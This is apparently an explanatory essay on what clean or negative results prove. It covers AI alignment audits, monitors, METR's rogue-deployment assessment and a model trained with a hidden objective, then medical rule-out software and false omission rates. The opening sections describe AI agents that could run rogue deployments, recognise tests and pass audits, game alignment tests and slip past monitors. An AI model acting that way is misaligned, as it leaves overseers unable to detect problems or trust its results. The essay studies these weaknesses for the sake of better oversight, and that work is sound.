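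METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. If it had reasoned only from incidents, it might have treated the absence of a known rogue deployment as evidence that the agents were safe. The reassuring part of its conclusion is about what the agents could do, so METR didn't need to show that they had no wish to misbehave. It did need to judge their abilities correctly, and it expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

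In a summary of its work, METR (2026) includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the evidence about capabilities, alongside test results and public information about how AI performs in practice. Listing these absences lets readers ask, for each one, whether anyone would have seen the evidence if it existed. Some abilities would be noticed because a company whose AI had them would sell them, but an ability to evade the company's security might leave no such trace.

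The process could also keep criticism of a company from being published. Until a company approved private information for publication, it could leave the exercise without METR revealing that it had left. Companies could also redact private information, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the redactions mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions and describes these limits candidly, but because of them, readers should not treat the absence of criticism of a company as a finding in its favour.

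### Planting a problem in a model

The most direct way to measure how well an audit detects problems is to train a model to have a known problem and see whether auditors find it, much as airport security is tested with planted items. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when users would not want it to. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do.

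The three teams that found the hidden aim had access to the model's internals and its training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only send the model messages and read its replies, roughly as most outside auditors can. Three successes in four leave the detection rate as uncertain as the three collapsed lungs in four did in Alicante, and the exercise tested only one planted problem. The teams also knew it was an exercise, which probably made them search harder than they would in a routine audit.

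Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. According to its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%, which still meant usually missing a problem that researchers knew was there. A clean report from a single run would therefore have been very weak evidence. Even if the agent never raised false alarms, such a report would reduce the chance of this problem only from 5% to about 4.4%. These agents are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

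Real incidents can serve as test cases too. Anthropic checked whether its current defences would have stopped the three incidents it first disclosed:

| Defence | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Security classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude's autonomous coding mode | Would have blocked two |
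| New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Would have caught two |

These cases are more realistic than planted ones, but there are only three. Some of the monitors were also built after the incidents, so their designers may have known about these cases.

A planted problem has the opposite weakness because, like a planted weapon, it may be easier to find than a real one. If auditors miss it, we know their method has a gap. If they find it, we know the method works on problems of about that kind, but Anthropic's experience with the security exercise suggests that the next real problem may be different.

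### Do several clean results add up?

Developers rely on several checks together and do not claim that any single one is enough. They argue that a dangerous model would have to pass the audits, keep its plans out of its written reasoning, avoid the monitors and leave no trace in months of public use. Each of these is difficult, and a model is much less likely to manage all of them than any one. Bowman and colleagues argued along these lines for Opus 4. They were moderately confident both that it had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these general points were sufficient, so they also analysed each main route to harm separately.

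The argument is sound up to a point, but clean results count as fully separate evidence only if the checks would fail for different reasons. The same is true of repeated searches by one detector. Several of Anthropic's checks could fail together. A model that recognises tests could pass both the behavioural audit and a simulation of ordinary use. If earlier models did the same, their good record provides no separate support. A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Claude carried out the second stage of the search through 481 million transcripts, so the model being examined and the model examining it could share a tendency to excuse a certain kind of behaviour.

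Limited capability, the reason METR relied on most, is also less independent of the alignment assessment than it looks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 lists the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as a reason why it could not undermine that assessment. The same limits therefore support both the claim that a model can't do great damage and the claim that it can't hide misbehaviour. A much more capable model would weaken both claims at once, so a developer who counted them as separate reassurances would be overconfident.

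Another common problem is that training can make a good test result misleading. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a developer's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game them. Adding more tests of the same type would not settle this. Better results on a test kept out of training are stronger evidence of real improvement, and Anthropic's newer models did improve on a test of biased reasoning that the company had held out. Even a held-out test, however, can resemble the training too closely.

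Some checks have different weaknesses. Public use can reveal misbehaviour even if a model recognises tests, but only when someone notices and reports the harm. Outside testers may try scenarios that the developer has not considered, as the UK AI Security Institute did. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In the PyPI incident, this provided weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge for themselves. That would help here, because an outsider who knows only that five checks found nothing cannot tell whether the checks share the same weaknesses.

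## Should negative reports be evaluated separately?

Many evaluations combine an AI system's negative reports and its alarms in a single score, such as accuracy. There is a case for evaluating negative reports separately, because they fail differently from alarms and people act on them differently. One counterargument is that the usual measures already provide all the information a separate evaluation would.

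### What equal accuracy can hide

Device A, from the earlier example, examines 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon. Device B examines the same bags and makes the same number of errors, but more of its errors are misses.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Weapons missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 990 | 940 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90.5% |
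| False omission rate | 0.11% | 0.67% |

A buyer who sees only the accuracy has no reason to prefer either device, although B misses six times as many weapons.

The buyer should have asked for the sensitivity. Anyone who knows the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can work out the whole table, including the false omission rate, so a separate evaluation of the negative reports would add nothing here.

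The reply is less convincing when a system looks for more than one kind of problem. Suppose two AI judges each check 1,000 clinical notes, of which 100 contain an invented fact, 100 lack an important fact and 800 have no faults. Judge C catches 90 of the invented facts and 10 of the omissions, while Judge D catches 50 of each. Both also flag 40 of the notes without faults, so they have the same sensitivity (50%), specificity (95%) and accuracy (86%).

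Each judge passes 860 notes. Before the check, 10% of notes have an omission. The rate is 5.8% among the notes that Judge D passes and 10.5% among those that Judge C passes, so a pass from C gives no reassurance about omissions. Neither accuracy nor a single sensitivity figure would show this problem. Fox and colleagues tested judges that were much more like C than D, and concluded that false content and omissions need separate detectors.

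Another argument for separate evaluation is that people act differently on a negative report than on an alarm. Suppose a guard searches every bag regardless of what the device reports, and finds 70% of the weapons it missed. Device A's ten misses then leave three weapons undetected and Device B's 60 leave 18, a difference of 15. If the guard instead stops at a negative report, the difference is 50, although the devices perform the same in both cases. This is a good reason to test a device in the workflow where people will use it, but that test would have to cover alarms too.

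### When sensitivity and specificity pull apart

Sensitivity and specificity may not be enough to show whether software that removes cases from review helps. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. Most of them work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper is research, not an FDA rule.

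Researchers usually test such software on mammograms that radiologists have already read, and assume that the radiologists would read the remaining ones the same way. Removing a mammogram can then cancel a correct recall or a needless one but can't create either, so sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall. Almost any such study will find lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

In one US study that Fan and colleagues re-analysed, removing 19.3% of mammograms lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. About 0.7% of the mammograms showed cancer. For every 30,000 mammograms, that means about 200 fewer needless recalls and about one more missed cancer.

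Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. Fan and colleagues use 162. Earlier researchers inferred that figure from how American radiologists behave, assuming that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance. By that standard the software did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A patient might reject the assumption, since radiologists may recall women partly to avoid being sued.

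The negative predictive value (NPV) could help to settle the question, but calculating it requires following up women whom neither the software nor the radiologist flagged. Fan and colleagues' method needs only the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. These are enough to compare results with and without the software, because a cancer missed in both cases does not affect the difference.

Fan and colleagues applied their method to a Norwegian study in which software would have removed up to 70% of mammograms. At 70%, recalls would have fallen from 320 to 120 per 10,000 examinations and detected cancers from 61 to 53. Only about 24 needless recalls would have been avoided for each additional cancer missed, and they found no significant improvement. Their method judges negative reports and alarms together, which is one reason not to evaluate negative reports entirely separately. However,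 a patient can't learn from it how often a negative report is wrong.

### How a separate score could mislead

The false omission rate is the most natural score for negative reports, but it depends on how common the target is, so rates from different populations can't be compared directly. Suppose the maker of Device B tests it at an airport where one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon. Its false omission rate is now 0.07%, lower than Device A's 0.11%, which was measured where weapons were ten times as common. Both devices still have an accuracy of about 90%. A buyer who compared the two false omission rates would choose Device B, even though it still misses 60% of the weapons.

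Counting only misses is also flawed, because it rewards a system for flagging everything. Suppose two boxes with no sensors screen 200 bags, half of which contain a weapon. One box sounds an alarm for a random half of the bags, and the other sounds it for every bag. Both are useless, and each classifies about 100 bags correctly, an accuracy of about 50%. But the random box misses about 50 weapons and the other misses none, so counting only misses would give the second box a perfect score.

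A developer can prevent this by also reporting the share of cases the system clears, which was only 9% for the Danish chest X-ray program.

These objections rule out a single separate score, but not examining the negative reports separately. Someone still has to check a sample of them and break down the misses by type and severity. Without that check, the sensitivity in the usual table may be badly wrong. The results can go in the same table as the false alarms.

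### What regulators and reporting standards require

In the US, the requirements depend largely on whether a person will still examine the case. One FDA category covers triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans. According to the federal regulations (eCFR), such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and normal care "remains the default option for all cases". The maker must show that the triage works, for example that clinicians reach urgent scans sooner. The label must state the accuracy of the underlying algorithm, but the rule does not specifically require a figure for negative reports.

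Triage software can leave the patients it misses worse off than if no software were used, because alerts about other patients may push the missed patients' scans down the queue. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists this risk.

A device that removed cases from the queue would not fit this category. By law, a new type of device goes into class III, the strictest, and needs premarket approval unless the FDA decides that a lower class is enough. The FDA chose a lower class in 2018 for IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

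US rules already require separate figures for negative reports from retinal diagnostic software like IDx-DR, which can be used without a clinician checking the image. According to the eCFR, the maker must measure sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values for each condition, with confidence intervals. The label must give the performance for each possible output, including the negative one.

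In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to conditionally exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from review before sale. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made such software less safe. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA disagreed because the patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. Users rarely discover misses themselves for the same reason.

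Europe has gone further in allowing rule-out use. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reports that Vara, whose software the German screening study used, announced a European certification in September 2026. It lets Vara's system report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. In England, NICE allows DERM to discharge patients, provided its accuracy is monitored and other conditions are met. Two American radiology organisations had earlier asked the FDA to hold off on software of this kind. One reason, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, was the lack of research-based criteria for ensuring that a program works equally well at different hospitals.

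Reporting standards apply to published studies, not products. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, a checklist for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease (EQUATOR Network, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Researchers who follow it tabulate the system's results against the true diagnoses, so readers can calculate both the miss rate and the false omission rate. They also report confidence intervals, how they handled unclear results, and whether their data resemble the population in which people will use the system.

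The checklist requires less information about which cases the system missed. Researchers must report how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, but not what share of the severe cases the system missed. They must describe an error analysis only "if undertaken". In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the space beside that item is blank.

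### What jurors make of a false omission rate

Error rates for negative reports may also matter in court. Grayson Baird's team at Brown University asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing something on a scan. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer, with each person randomly assigned one of five versions of the story. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

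| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative reports are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

It helped the radiologist's defence little if an AI had missed the same abnormality, and the small difference from the version with no AI could be chance. Disclosing the AI's 1% false omission rate reduced support for the patient from 50% to 34% in the brain bleed case, but by only seven percentage points in the cancer case. With about 136 people reading each version, the seven-point drop could easily be chance.

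The 1% figure is poor evidence for either side. If 1% of scans show a bleed, the box with no sensor also has a false omission rate of 1%, and its agreement with the radiologist would mean nothing. The miss rate would have been more useful to the jurors. If the software misses only 2% of bleeds, missing this one suggests an unusually difficult scan, which a careful radiologist might also misread. If it misses half of them, missing this one is much weaker evidence that the scan was difficult.

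It is also unclear why the disclosure worked. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researcher Michael Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic", and that they have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes errors. That explanation fits the version with false alarms well. But a 1% false omission rate makes an AI seem very good, so jurors may instead have excused the radiologist because even such a reliable system missed the bleed. Testing a false omission rate of, say, 20% could distinguish these explanations. If Bernstein is right, disclosing that rate should help the radiologist at least as much as disclosing the 1% rate did.

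A real jury hears witnesses and discusses the case, so the percentages should not be taken as predictions. The direction of the pressure on radiologists is still worrying. Baird says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This risk gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI's alarms, but no extra reason to search a scan that the AI has passed.

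In a follow-up study, 53% of mock jurors held the radiologist liable when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice, a smaller share than in the comparison group. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second review would also protect a radiologist from liability when the AI has missed the abnormality.

### What an informative negative report would contain

IDx-DR comes closer than most systems to giving a negative report that a reader can interpret. It reads "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". The FDA's 2018 decision, which Innolitics reproduces, shows how much information supports that report.

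A negative report should first state what the system examined and what it did not. IDx-DR's label warns that the program does not look for glaucoma or any other eye disease, and that it works only with one model of camera. Good evidence supports including this information, since language models often misjudge coverage when they have to guess it. Including it also takes little effort when software does the searching, since the software can record which files it opened.

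The blog post *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026) describes a false negative reported without such a record. An AI agent searched a company's chat messages, got no results and told its user that an event had never happened, although it had. One query contained a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the chat software returned an empty result instead of an error. Another query produced so much output that the system saved it to a file, which the agent never opened. A record listing both the queries and the unread file would have given the user a chance to notice these problems.

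The report should also give the miss rate by severity, with its uncertainty. In IDx-DR's main trial, 198 people had more than mild retinopathy and the program missed 25 of them, a miss rate of 12.6% (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). The program found everyone whose retinopathy was above a certain grade, so those misses were among the milder cases. But it also missed three of 19 people in whom a separate type of scan had revealed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight. Someone with a negative result would want to know both facts, which can't be learned from the program's NPV of 95.7%.

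This element takes the most effort, because severe cases are usually the rarest. By the rule of three, a maker needs about 300 severe cases with no misses to show that a program misses at most 1% of them. People also have to agree on what counts as severe. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of facts in clinical notes, the models agreed barely more often than chance. A different pair of models, given written criteria, agreed much better, but they also graded a different set of facts. Two clinicians who checked grades based on these criteria agreed exactly with 25 of 32 and were within one grade on the rest.

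A planted test case can show whether the search was working. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a message exists, a 95% chance that a working search finds it if it does, and a 10% chance that a faulty filter makes the search return nothing. After an empty result, the chance that the message exists is 13%. If the same search, with the same filter, then finds a different message that the user knows is there, the chance that the first message exists falls to 5%.

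The test case has to pass through the same filters as the real search. In the blog post's example, the agent's test query succeeded because it did not use the faulty filter. The post illustrates the practice with four invented messages but does not measure how much it helps. For a database search, the test takes one more query. But one success is weak evidence about a detector's miss rate, which takes dozens of planted cases or more to measure.

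A system also needs a way to report that it can't tell. In the trial, IDx-DR returned "insufficient quality" for 38 people whose true condition specialists could establish, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. If the program had called all 38 negative, its miss rate would have risen from 12.6% to 16.8%. With the label, clinicians know to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. Similarly, a search tool can mark a result as incomplete when it shows only part of what it found.

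The evidence for this outcome is good, but it requires extra work. About 35% of people in the trial needed more than one attempt at the photographs, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. A maker could lower a program's miss rate by having it decline every difficult case, so the report should state how often the program declines.

Finally, a negative report should include a date for repeating the search. The FDA counted repeat screening as a safeguard against IDx-DR's misses, since retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a later screening may find what an earlier one missed. Repeating the test immediately would achieve little. When researchers photographed 24 people ten times each, the program gave 23 of them the same result every time. A year later, the disease may have reached a stage that the program reliably detects. The safeguard requires a visit each year, and it fails if a patient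 takes the negative result as a reason not to come back.

For software, the timing of a repeat check can be based on attackers' tools instead of the natural course of a disease. These tools catch up with an auditor's in roughly a year, so a company should repeat a security audit at least that often, and sooner if the code changes.
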